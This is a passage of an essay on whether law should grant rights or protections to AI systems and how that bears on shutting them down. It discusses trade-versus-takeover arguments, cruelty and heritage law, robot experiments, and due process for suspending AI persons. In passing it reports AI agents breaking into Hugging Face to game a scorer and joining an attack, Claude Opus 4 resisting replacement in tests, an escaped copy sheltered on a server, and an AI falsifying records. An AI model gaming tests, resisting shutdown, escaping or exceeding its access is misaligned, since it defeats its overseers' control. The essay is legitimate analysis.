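Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But this evidence may not apply to AI systems, which might be able to copy themselves and quickly change the balance of power between themselves and humans.

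### When the assumptions fail

The argument applies only to an AI with lasting goals that trade can serve. It would not cover the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because they were trying to get a test's scorer to accept their answers, and nobody would have sold them that. A system that cares only about its current task has no use for future profits. A system whose main goal is to get rid of humans would not agree to leave them alone in exchange for anything.

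The argument also requires both sides to expect to lose something in a conflict. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful division that gives them more. An AI that was certain to win without damaging anything would expect to get everything, so no offer could satisfy it. Between these extremes, peace may be possible only on terms that are bad for humans. If the AI had a 90 per cent chance of winning the same war, it would expect 72 per cent from fighting, and humans might have to settle for slightly more than 8 per cent. The argument is about avoiding war, and it doesn't rule out a peaceful settlement in which humans lose most of what they have.

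Courts must enforce promises to AI systems, and legislatures must leave the systems' property alone even when the systems become rich. Salib and Goldstein do not think this requires giving AI systems the vote. Foreign companies cannot vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would end the trade. The Portuguese example counts against this. The Inquisition ruined valuable merchants even though this hurt the country, because it kept their property while other people suffered the losses. The model cannot represent this because it treats humanity as a single player. One government short of money could seize its AI systems' assets, and systems everywhere might conclude that human promises are worthless.

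The model also treats AI systems as a single player. This is reasonable if all the copies share a goal and can coordinate. Otherwise a court has to work out which copy made a promise, and a copy that breaks a promise could hide among a thousand others.

The most doubtful assumption is that humans will still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at the job. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. An AI that was better than humans at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its servers, so that it could use all its computing power for something it valued more.

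Salib and Goldstein admit that this depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, which people don't need to survive, it can pay its workers in energy or medicine. If it is short of energy, humans are using up what it needs most, and it would do better to take the power stations and let people starve. An energy shortage is a realistic possibility, since data centres already use a great deal of electricity. They reply that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors and end the shortage. It might, but the argument also has a more general problem, which is that comparative advantage shows that hiring a worker can be better than leaving her idle, not that it is better than taking her land.

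*Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes a social contract between humans and AI, considers the objection that a superintelligent system might sign the contract and later abandon it. One of its answers is that AI systems would also want protection from one another, which could give even a very strong system a reason to support the law. But if humans contributed nothing, the AI systems could protect one another under a contract that left humans out.

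### Arming a dangerous system

The most common objection is that rights would give resources to the AI systems we should trust least, which could then buy computing power, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that weak systems could do little harm with the money, and the strongest would not need it. Moderately powerful systems, they argue, would attack us anyway, so at worst the rights would postpone the conflict. They concede that the delay could be disastrous if an AI that humans might have defeated used its earnings to become unbeatable.

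Only the first game supports the word "anyway". If developers could keep moderately powerful systems under control for years, giving those systems money would create a new danger. The claim about weak systems is also partly true by definition, because Salib and Goldstein would probably not class a system as weak if a little money could make it dangerous. A legislature could not be certain which systems were weak, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it will be hard to tell when moderately powerful ones are about to arrive.

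Salib and Goldstein's main safeguard is to attach duties to the rights. An AI that owns property has something to lose, so courts could fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business. They suggest forbidding AI systems to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. The systems might have to record what they used their computing power for and give regulators copies of their weights. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the system become ungovernable, since the breach might not yet have hurt anyone. Salib and Goldstein also oppose a right to privacy, which AI systems could use to hide new abilities, and a right to self-improvement, which could quickly make the systems much more powerful than humans. They oppose a right to reproduce because a system can copy itself far more easily than people can raise a child.

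These are sensible conditions, but a fine deters only a system that expects to still need its money. A system about to become too strong to punish would ignore it. Regulators would have to discover the breach before then, and the system would have a strong incentive to falsify its records.

A related objection is that the rights would weaken human control and be hard to take back, because many people would come to depend on AI systems that had customers, employees and savings. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would unite to override the rights after a frightening attack. This answer undermines their argument, which requires AI systems to trust that the rights will last, because an honest system could lose its rights and property over another system's crime. As a partial solution, Alexander and Simon would let the government switch off a dangerous system after due process without abolishing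 the other systems' rights. They add that a system may be less willing to cooperate if people can delete it whenever they like. Hoel and Aguirre, who want a human being to control every AI system, would presumably oppose granting these rights at all.

Developers might reject the proposal too. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Salib discusses whether companies could profit from AI systems that have rights. A company that spent billions on training a system would not want it to leave and work for itself. The system could perhaps owe the company a share of its earnings, like a graduate repaying a student loan. If that were not enough, the rights would discourage companies from building such systems. Some people would consider that a benefit, but it would be a small one if developers in other countries kept building them.

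Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights as soon as AI systems could reliably use them to their own advantage, and in any case before they became moderately powerful. Today's systems sometimes make terrible bargains. One customer reportedly talked a chatbot into an 80 per cent discount on an £8,000 order. The law usually lets children cancel their contracts because they, too, may make bad bargains.

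### Selling computing power to an AI system

If Congress adopted the proposal, a cloud provider could knowingly rent a server to an AI system. The system could open an account in its own name and pay from its own earnings, and the transaction would be no more suspicious than renting office space to a company.

An escaped copy is a harder case, because a right to make contracts does not settle who owns the weights. If the developer still owned them, the copy could lawfully buy a server but have no right to run on it, and even an honest provider would be doing business with a customer that was itself the developer's trade secret. *Against Coercion* proposes to avoid this by giving an AI system inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs to exist. The developer could then no longer accuse the woman with the server of misusing its property. But somebody would have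 to pay for the computing power, and a gift of it would be the kind of one-sided transfer that Salib and Goldstein think humans would be tempted to take back.

An offence of helping AI systems would have to distinguish lawful dealing from sheltering. The broad draft could not do this, because it would criminalise the trade with AI systems that is supposed to keep the peace. The narrow draft would need little change, because it applies only once a court has named the system in a shutdown order. Similarly, banks may already serve a customer until the government puts that customer on a sanctions list.

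Before any order is issued, the best sign that someone is sheltering an AI system would be concealment rather than payment. A provider that sells to a system under its own name and keeps records for the regulator is doing business, whatever it charges. Someone who gives the system a false identity, or hides its server from inspectors, is helping it avoid the duties that come with its rights. If legislators made it a crime for an AI system to break those duties, anyone who deliberately helped it do so could be an accomplice.

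If AI systems could trade lawfully, some kinds of help would also look more suspicious. The copy may now have no way to pay its rent except through the woman's bank account. If it could open its own account, a jury would want to know why it was still using hers.

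## Protecting machines without making them persons

A legislature that doesn't want AI systems to own money or sign contracts could still protect them. English law forbids people to demolish their own historic houses without permission or to torture their own dogs, although houses and dogs are legally things rather than persons. These laws put duties on people without giving the house or the dog any rights.

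### Robotaxis and delivery robots

Ordinary criminal law protects machines because somebody owns them. In August 2025 San Francisco's district attorney charged a man with four counts of vandalism against Waymo's driverless taxis. The SF District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) alleges that he put a traffic cone on one car's sensors, damaged another's tyres and stamped on a third's windscreen until it caved in, with a passenger inside. The announcement does not report the outcome of the case.

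The charges came under section 594 of California's Penal Code, which punishes anyone who maliciously damages someone else's property. The section treats a robotaxi like any other property, so Waymo could destroy the same cars without breaking this law. In an earlier case of 17 tyre slashings, the same prosecutor spoke of "the destruction of other people's property" (KQED's *Man Charged in 17 Waymo Tire Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis Cameras*).

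Delivery robots are also protected as property, even where statutes give them rights. Florida gives a delivery robot on a pavement "all the rights and duties applicable to a pedestrian", provided that it doesn't unreasonably get in people's way. This is a traffic rule for the benefit of the company that runs the robot, so kicking the robot over is still property damage rather than assault.

Hacking laws give similar protection to an AI system without a body. If a stranger broke into the woman's cloud account and deleted the escaped copy, he would probably commit a computer crime, but the law would treat her and the cloud provider as his victims. She could delete the copy herself at any time.

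### Cruelty laws

An 1829 New York statute shows how cruelty law departed from property law. It protected owners by punishing people who maliciously killed or maimed livestock "belonging to another". The same sentence of the statute also punished people who cruelly beat or tortured such an animal "whether belonging to himself or another", so owners could be punished for cruelty to their own livestock.

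Under England's Animal Welfare Act 2006, a person commits an offence if he causes a protected animal unnecessary suffering and knew, or should have known, that his conduct would do so. Anyone responsible for an animal, even temporarily, must also take reasonable steps to meet its needs, such as a suitable diet and place to live. The maximum sentence for causing unnecessary suffering is five years in prison.

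Animals cannot enforce the laws that protect them. In 2018 an animal rights group in Oregon sued in the name of a horse called Justice, seeking the cost of his future care from his former owner, who had admitted criminally neglecting him. An appeals court rejected the case in 2022 because a horse cannot be a party to a lawsuit. The state had been able to prosecute the owner without giving the horse any legal standing.

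A similar statute for AI systems would bind developers and operators. It would probably bind the woman too, because she is in charge of the copy from day to day. She might then owe the copy a duty of care without having any right to possess it, like someone who has taken in a stolen dog.

But cruelty law depends on suffering, and nobody knows whether an AI system can suffer or what would hurt it. The 2006 Act, like the 2022 Act on animal sentience, lets ministers add invertebrates. Under the 2006 Act, they can do so only if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can feel pain or suffer. A legislature could handle the uncertainty about AI in the same way, by passing a cruelty law that covered no system until an official made a similar finding.

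The word "unnecessary" is also open to broad interpretation. Many American states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, so a farmer may legally do things to a pig that would be crimes if done to a dog. A statute on AI that exempted customary ways of training models would exempt most of what developers do to them.

### Heritage laws

Heritage law protects buildings, which cannot suffer. In England it is a crime to demolish a listed building, one the government has recognised as historically or architecturally important, without official consent. An owner who does so can go to prison for up to two years. Owners may still live in a listed building, sell it, or apply for consent to change it.

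American law gives some artists a comparable power. Under the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, the artist, rather than the work itself, has a right to stop the owner of certain works "of recognized stature" from destroying them. In 2013 a New York developer whitewashed the graffiti on warehouses that he owned and planned to demolish. A judge awarded the artists $6.75 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in 2020.

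A model that millions of people have talked to is a historical record whether or not it feels anything, so a law could forbid developers to delete the weights of important models when they retire them. Legal deposit may be a good precedent. British publishers must give the British Library a copy of nearly every book they publish, and a similar rule could require developers to deposit the weights of retired models in a sealed archive. The archive would need strong security because it would hold many companies' trade secrets and possibly some dangerous models.

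This would do little to protect the copy on the woman's server. If the developer has the same weights, deleting her copy destroys nothing unique except any notes and memories it has built up since it escaped. It would also not stop a developer from retraining a model, as long as the developer kept the earlier version.

### Darling's argument for protecting social robots

*Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (Darling, 2012) considers whether legislators should protect social robots, which interact with people as companions, in much the same way as animals. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, doesn't claim that the robots feel anything. One of her arguments, in extracts reprinted in barnoldlaw's *Silicon Rights* (2012), is that if most people want such a law, ignoring them could cause discontent and even lead some to take justice into their own hands.

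Darling's better-known argument comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought that people owe duties only to rational beings, and that animals are not rational. In Kant's view, a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work does not wrong the dog, but he damages his own humanity, because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". She extends this reasoning to robots that behave like living things.

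Flattery's *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that people who regularly treat lifelike robots badly become more likely to treat humans badly, and the second is that people should avoid doing anything that has this effect. It follows that people should avoid treating such robots badly, and a law against it would protect humans.

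The philosopher Paula Sweeney objects that people know a robot feels no pain but believe that a dog does, so smashing robots need not train anyone to hurt beings that can feel. Flattery replies that moral reactions depend more on what people see than on what they believe. When the company Boston Dynamics published a video of an employee kicking its robot dog, many viewers were upset, although they knew it was a machine. The example shows that people react, but not that suppressing the reaction weakens it or that the effect carries over to other situations. Surgeons, for example, learn to cut into people without flinching and do not generally become violent at home.

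Even if both premises are true, they may not justify a law. Flattery considers the objection that heavy drinking and stressful jobs also make people treat others worse, yet few people would ban them all. He points out that the argument gives people a reason not to build robots that seem to feel, which would remove the risk instead of managing it. He allows exceptions, such as a robot that needs a lifelike manner to care for patients. Avoiding building such robots in most cases seems a more natural conclusion than creating a new criminal offence, at least while lifelike robots are rare.

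Darling recognises that a statute would be hard to draft, because it would have to define social robots, their mistreatment and their death. A program on a rented server has no face or body, so her argument would apply to the woman's copy only if conversation is enough to make it lifelike.

### What the experiments found

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports the clearest experiment, with 85 participants, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to, telling them it was afraid of the dark.

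Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched it off after hearing the plea took ten seconds on average, while those who switched it off without hearing one took just under five. Some who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, but others said they were curious or afraid of doing something wrong. People were no more likely to leave a chatty, humorous robot on than a businesslike one.

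Other experiments show that people easily overcome this reluctance. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies in which participants gave a robot what they took to be electric shocks. Many were uncomfortable, but all of them went up to the maximum shock, compared with 40 per cent in the equivalent experiment with a human victim. In another study, every participant destroyed a small robot with a hammer when told to.

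By contrast, everyone refused in a workshop where Darling had groups play with robot baby dinosaurs for about 45 minutes and then told them to destroy the toys. This was not a controlled experiment, as Flattery says, but the difference suggests that getting to know a robot matters. A more formal study, *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015), gives some support. When asked to strike a robot, people with more empathy tended to hesitate longer, especially if the robot came with a story about itself.

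All these experiments measure how people treat robots, but Darling's argument depends on how they treat people or animals afterwards. Flattery knows of no study showing that mistreating robots causes anyone to mistreat humans. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) reports the closest result, a correlation between verbally abusing robots and general antisocial tendencies, but those tendencies may lead people to abuse robots rather than the reverse.

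Supporters therefore rely on comparisons with video games and animal cruelty. The American Psychological Association has found an association between violent video games and aggression, but not a proven link with real violence. Research connects cruelty to animals with violence towards people, but has not established which causes the other, or whether a lack of empathy causes both. Flattery thinks the animal evidence is more relevant because robots, like animals, have bodies. He also notes that no ethics board would approve an experiment to find out whether participants go on to assault someone, which explains why direct evidence is missing. Even so, a legislature would be creating a crime based on a plausible guess. Researchers could test for smaller effects, such as whether people who have just struck a robot give less help to a stranger.

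### Cheap precautions for possible welfare

A separate argument concerns the AI system's own welfare. If there is a modest chance that a system has moral status, developers should take precautions that cost little, even if the system probably feels nothing. Someone who would pay $60,000 a year to prevent a harm they knew was real should be willing to pay $600 a year to prevent the same harm if it had a 1 per cent chance of being real.

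Storing a model costs about that much. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which cost roughly $50 a month to keep in ordinary cloud storage. Keeping the model available to the public is far more expensive because it needs specialised computers, so the same argument gives much less support to keeping every model running.

The argument is sound but incomplete. The chance is not obviously negligible, judging by the survey of AI researchers that Rost cites, but a precaution must also help if the worry is justified. Storing a model's weights afterwards does nothing about any suffering while it was working. Storage helps only if deletion is bad for the model, or if somebody later learns how to make amends.

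Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) is the most developed example of such a precaution. The company promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of models it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it has about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

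In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were broadly neutral about its retirement. They included requests that Anthropic standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic acted on both requests. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

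The interviews are weak evidence of a model's preferences, because the company controls the training that shapes how the model describes itself. But they take few resources, and the transcripts may be useful to researchers who know more.

Anthropic also had a safety reason for promising to store its models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but behaved in worrying ways when no ethical means were available. A model that expects the company to store it might have less reason to resist. Whether the promise has this effect depends on whether the model believes it and cares about being stored, but the possibility gives a company some reason to make the promise even if its models feel nothing.

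Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, called the steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs" in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. But they are company policy, not law, and a model could not enforce them. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive customers, so a regulator might object if Anthropic secretly deleted a model it advertised as preserved, but the company could probably change the policy openly. The promise also lasts only as long as Anthropic does. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors would treat the weights as an asset to sell, and they might not find a model with no buyer worth the cost of storing. A deposit law would solve this problem.

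### Whether protection would obstruct a shutdown

Horstmann's experiment gives some reason to worry that legal protection would make dangerous systems harder to stop. A robot's brief plea persuaded nearly a third of the people who heard it to leave the robot on. The robot was harmless and nobody needed to switch it off, so the result is weak evidence of how people would act in an emergency. But an engineer who also feared prosecution for cruelty might delay a shutdown to get legal advice.

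Existing law suggests that protecting AI systems need not prevent their shutdown. The Animal Welfare Act does not treat killing an animal "in an appropriate and humane manner" as causing it unnecessary suffering. Heritage protection for weights conflicts with a shutdown even less, since the file survives when the program stops, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the weights after a shutdown order. A cruelty law for AI should state that switching off a system in good faith is never an offence.

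Broader proposals are harder to reconcile with shutting a system down quickly. For *A Universal Declaration of AI Rights* (2025), Tomlinson and Torrance asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to agree on a list of rights for AI systems. The resulting 21 rights include a right to existence and a right to "cessation under ethical due process". Because the system itself would hold these rights, a developer would have to justify each shutdown in advance.

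### Whether it would reward machines that seem to feel

Darling acknowledges that legal protection could raise the market value of social robots and speed up their spread, and that companies might exploit people's emotional bonds with them. For example, a manufacturer could make a companion robot whimper when its owner tries to cancel the subscription. If the law also made it an offence to abandon the robot, the owner might keep paying for years. Rost writes in The Regulatory Review that companies could also use claims about AI's moral status to resist regulation, and that some critics already see talk of uncertainty about that status as a corporate strategy.

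One reply is to base protection on scientific evidence about how a system works, not on how it behaves towards customers. That is the right principle, but scientists do not agree on what would count as evidence. Another reply is to require manufacturers to show that their robots are machines, for instance with a transparent panel. Flattery doubts that this would prevent the effect Darling fears, because people react to a lifelike robot even when they know it is a machine. His own principle, to make robots look as little like feeling creatures as possible, deals with both problems. A deposit law also avoids the bad incentive, because it covers models whether or not they show emotion.

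### Whether it would draw concern away from people and animals

Joanna Bryson argues that robots should be treated as slaves, partly because treating them like people dehumanises real people and diverts care and resources from humans. Tomlinson and Torrance reply that rights are not zero-sum, and that extending them to new groups has historically made societies more just without taking rights from anyone else.

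Some experimental evidence supports Bryson. Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, reports five main experiments by Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill on how emotionally capable machines affect people's view of humans. In one, 195 people watched a humanoid robot either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more mind to it, and were then more willing to accept harsh treatment of employees, such as replacing their hot meals with shakes. In another, 331 people read about a company's virtual assistant and could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of the company's human staff. They donated less often if the assistant had strong emotional skills.

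Unlike the studies of robot abuse, these experiments measure an effect on how people treat other people. But nobody in them mistreated a machine, so they don't support Darling's argument. They also concern how a machine seems, not whether the law protects it, and the choices participants made were minor. The effect reversed when the robot had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, perhaps because nobody could then confuse it with a person. The results support making machines less humanlike more than they support refusing to protect them.

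Tomlinson and Torrance are right that a dog loses no legal protection when a robot gains some. But money and attention are limited, and an inspector who investigates cruelty to chatbots has less time to investigate cruelty to dogs. This is a serious objection to a cruelty law for AI while nobody can show that any system suffers, but a weak objection to making developers store the weights of old models, which would cost them little.

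## Shutdown and rescue if an AI system had rights

A law that protects AI systems as things can make an exception for shutdown, but a right to exist is harder to limit. If an AI system had that right, an official who switched it off might be violating the right, and a person who hid the system from the official might claim to be saving a life.

Companies are legal persons, but they don't raise this problem because the state that creates a company can also dissolve it. Alexander and Simon therefore consider AI systems that the law recognises as natural persons, whose basic rights no state can revoke. They don't think any present system qualifies. A candidate might have to reason, govern itself, remain the same individual over time and have feelings, and they would also expect it to be inclined to act morally and able to keep promises. A system that nobody could ever make safe would probably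 not qualify, so people could switch it off like any other machine. This covers many of the systems people most want to be able to stop, but not a system that qualifies and later becomes dangerous.

### Suspension and deletion

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian that giving AI systems rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", a remark quoted in the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship's *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights* (2026). The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said that giving robots rights would be "the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history". Alexander and Simon say that Yuval Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, share the worry. Most American voters seem to agree. In a June 2026 poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 77 per cent said that AI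 should always be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

Alexander and Simon reply by distinguishing a kill switch, which deletes the system, from an off-switch, which stops it but saves its weights and its state (the memory and other data that change as it runs). An off-switch therefore lets somebody restart the system later where it left off.

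One proposal would give an AI person a right to continuity of existence, meaning a right to keep its state, remain a single individual and not be permanently deleted. Suspension is compatible with that right. It takes away the system's liberty, which governments may restrict much more readily than life. A health officer can confine someone with a dangerous infection, and a judge can commit a person whose mental illness makes him dangerous. Courts that balance these rights usually require the least restrictive measure that achieves the purpose, so deleting a system would fail that test if suspending it would protect people.

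Suspension should also be easier to bear than confinement, because a prisoner experiences his time in prison and ages during it. Alexander and Simon compare suspension to dreamless sleep and say that the system gives up no future opportunities. That is plausible if the suspension lasts a week but not if it lasts twenty years, because by then the system's work would be obsolete and some of the people it knew would be dead.

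They accept that endless suspension amounts to deletion, so they propose that a panel review each case at intervals, perhaps requiring the government to show that no new technique could make the system safe. One precedent they cite gives a reason to doubt such reviews. American states may confine some sex offenders after their sentences end, for as long as the offenders remain dangerous. By 2015, Minnesota's programme had not fully discharged anyone in about 20 years. A suspended AI system would be even easier to forget, since it costs almost nothing to store and can't object.

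### How much process a suspension would need

The US Constitution forbids the government from depriving any person of "life, liberty, or property" without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that officials could stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing, because he would get one afterwards. The decision set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires. Alexander and Simon cite this test but do not apply it. The factors lead to quite different results for suspending an AI system and deleting one.

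One factor is how much the person stands to lose. An AI person would lose a little if it were suspended for a day, more if it were suspended for a year, and everything if it were deleted.

Another is the risk of a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it. Alexander and Simon would let a trusted AI system without rights watch AI persons and quickly suspend any that showed signs of danger. They suggest the "Scientist AI" proposed by Bengio, one of the critics they are answering, as an example. Suppose that the monitor watches 100,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous, and that it catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will suspend 99 dangerous systems and 999 harmless ones. A hearing would therefore be very valuable, but it could take place after the suspension, because a mistaken suspension, unlike a mistaken deletion, can mostly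 be undone by restarting the system.

The remaining factor is the government's interest, which includes public safety and the cost of holding hearings. Courts have long let officials act before a hearing in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy poultry it considered rotten without first hearing from the owner, since the owner could sue later. The case concerned property, so it is not authority for destroying a person, but it does support acting quickly when delay could hurt the public.

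Together, the factors would probably allow officials to suspend a dangerous system at once if a prompt hearing followed. Alexander and Simon suggest a board of humans and AI persons, with a right of appeal. Because the system would be unconscious, an agent it had chosen in advance would speak for it. They would allow deletion, if at all, only as a punishment after a trial and under the same standards as the death penalty.

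### Fast emergencies

The paper has a good answer to Bengio's specific point, which is that the law lets officials confine people first and give them a hearing later, and it could do the same with AI persons. But the paper is mostly about what the state may do, and OpenAI, not the state, stopped the agents in July. Due process binds only governments, but a private person who locks up an innocent man may be liable for false imprisonment. If the agents had been persons, OpenAI's engineers would therefore have needed a legal privilege to suspend them. A legislature could easily create one, as many states have done by letting shopkeepers briefly detain suspected thieves. Without it, a company's lawyers might spend the first hour of an emergency arguing about whether the company could legally suspend its agents.

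An engineer in a hurry may also have to cut the power, which would erase working memory that could be part of the individual the law is meant to protect. The law could require AI persons to save their state every few minutes so that they would lose very little in an abrupt shutdown.

The critics have a stronger case about controls other than shutdown. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends rights for some future AI systems, writes in *Debatable AI Persons* that even partial legal protections would hamper testing, confinement and involuntary modification as well as shutdown. Developers now retrain a misbehaving model without asking anyone's permission. Alexander and Simon would treat compulsory retraining like compulsory psychiatric treatment and have courts examine it very closely. That would be a real loss of control for developers when they most wanted to make changes.

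Alexander and Simon also expect a system to resist shutdown less if the law guarantees that someone will switch it back on. Like Anthropic's promise to store its models, the guarantee works only on a system that believes it and cares about its future. A capable system could read about Minnesota's record, which would make the guarantee harder to believe.

### Many copies

The paper is less convincing about copies. About 1,200 agents were on July's message board. If the legal person were the model, OpenAI could have stopped every agent running on it without ending anyone's existence, as long as it kept the weights and perhaps some of the agents' memories. If each agent were a person, OpenAI would have had to save up to 1,200 separate states. The storage might be affordable, since agents on the same model share one set of weights. The hearings would be much harder, and about 500 of the agents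 could say that they had never joined the attack.

Alexander and Simon partly avoid this difficulty by doubting that today's language models, which run as vast numbers of short-lived copies, have the lasting identity that personhood requires. They think identity would be easier to establish in a robot that has its own memory and hardware and can't be backed up. But a system might qualify as a person and then start copying itself. If every copy became a new person, the system could overwhelm the courts.

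A single hearing for all the copies that run on the same weights would be the obvious solution, because a flaw in the weights affects every copy. But governments have abused the power to confine groups. In 1900 San Francisco quarantined Chinatown because of plague, and a federal court ended the quarantine after finding that officials had drawn the boundary to leave out houses occupied by white people. Shared weights are a much better reason to confine a group than shared ancestry, and would probably justify suspending all 1,200 agents for a few days, but they would not justify deleting 500 agents for what the other 700 did.

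Copies that officials cannot find are a problem whether or not they have rights.

### When necessity excuses a crime

A person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm can sometimes plead necessity. The classic example is someone who steals food to avoid starving. California's courts require evidence of six things, set out in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *People v. Hsiung* (2026):

- The defendant acted to prevent a significant evil.
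- She had no adequate alternative.
- She did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
- She believed in good faith that her act was necessary.
- Her belief was reasonable.
- She had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

The danger must also be imminent, and the legislature must not already have decided the question the other way. In 2001 a California court refused the defence to a woman who had kept dozens of cats to save them from being put down, because state law allows shelters to put cats down.

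The necessity defence is even narrower in US federal courts and in England. The US Supreme Court has called it an open question whether federal judges can recognise the defence when Congress has not provided for it, and most of the offences a helper might commit are federal. English courts usually require a threat of death or serious injury to a person, so the law might have to recognise an AI system as a person before anyone who rescued it could rely on the defence.

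### Piglets, hens and ducks

No court has tried anyone for rescuing an AI system. The closest cases involve Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group from Berkeley, California. Its members take sick animals from farms and publicise the rescues, a practice they call open rescue.

In March 2017 Wayne Hsiung, a lawyer who co-founded the group, and Paul Picklesimer took two sick piglets from a Smithfield Foods farm in Utah. Prosecutors charged each man with two counts of burglary and one of theft, but the judge dismissed one burglary count for lack of evidence. The judge also barred the necessity defence and kept the group's video from the jury. According to The Intercept's *Activists Acquitted in Trial for Taking Piglets From Smithfield Foods* (2022), he allowed evidence about the piglets' health because it affected their value. Prosecutors valued them at $42.20 each. A vet testified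 that treating them would have cost hundreds of dollars and that they were very unlikely to survive on the farm. The jury acquitted both men in October 2022.

Activists celebrated the verdict as a "right to rescue", but a jury's verdict sets no precedent, and this jury never heard the legal argument for such a right. The evidence about value would also be of little use to someone who took an AI model, since the weights of a leading model are worth a great deal of money.

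Hsiung's trial in California concerned protests at an egg farm in 2018 and a duck farm in 2019. Prosecutors dropped the theft and burglary charges before it began. This limited the evidence he could offer, according to *Wayne Hsiung Found GUILTY in the Sonoma Rescue Trial*, by the activist outlet UnchainedTV. In November 2023 the jury convicted him of felony conspiracy to trespass and two misdemeanour counts of trespass. He served about half of a 90-day sentence (Roemer, 2026, *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*).

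On 30 April 2026 an appeals court reversed Hsiung's conspiracy conviction and one of his trespass convictions. Activists and the district attorney then disagreed about what the court had said about animals. The court did not decide whether a person can plead necessity for an animal. It assumed for the sake of argument that this might be possible, but held that Hsiung could not do so. He had planned the protests well in advance, with advice from lawyers and a vet, so he was not responding to an emergency. He had also complained to the authorities many times, but there was no evidence that he had sworn a formal complaint before a magistrate, who could have ordered a search. The court also quoted an earlier judge who had named the Underground Railroad among the unlawful acts that history may justify, but thought that people who defy the law must accept the consequences in the meantime.

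Hsiung won on a different point. He had carried a law professor's written opinion that the rescue was lawful, but the trial judge had not let the jury consider his belief that necessity justified it. The appeals court held that an honest mistake about the law can show that a defendant lacked the specific intent some crimes require. Simple trespass by refusing to leave doesn't require that intent, so the court upheld that conviction.

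California's attorney general objected that "a belief in necessity is now a defense", according to Roemer, and both sides asked the state's Supreme Court to review the case. In August Hsiung's lawyers announced that the state had dropped the charges behind the reversed convictions (Animal Activist Legal Defense Project's *State Dismisses Charges Against Animal Rights Activist After Appellate Court Reversal* (2026)). The ruling came too late for the trial of Zoe Rosenberg, another member of the group, who took four chickens from a Californian slaughterhouse. In October 2025 a jury convicted her of felony conspiracy and three misdemeanours, and she received a 90-day jail sentence.

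Hsiung's supporters fairly criticize the emergency rule. Roemer quotes Christopher Berry, a lawyer for the Nonhuman Rights Project, who argues that cruelty is still an emergency if it continues while the authorities refuse to act. But if courts dropped the imminence requirement, anyone who had failed to persuade an official could claim an emergency. Even then, the woman with the server would have a weaker case than Hsiung, because she has told the authorities nothing, while he told them everything he knew.

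### The server under three assumptions

Suppose Congress has passed the narrow draft, which makes it a crime to keep an AI system running after a court has ordered it shut down. The copy on the woman's server has harmed nobody. The likely results depend on what the copy is.

| What she does | The copy is a thing | The copy is a protected thing | The copy is a natural person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for its server before any order | Probably no crime | Probably no crime, but she may owe it care | Lawful |
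| Keeps it running after an order to suspend it | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Moves it to stop the developer from deleting it | No necessity defence | A defence only if the deletion is illegal and imminent | A strong defence |
| Erases it herself | Lawful | Depends on the statute | Possibly homicide |

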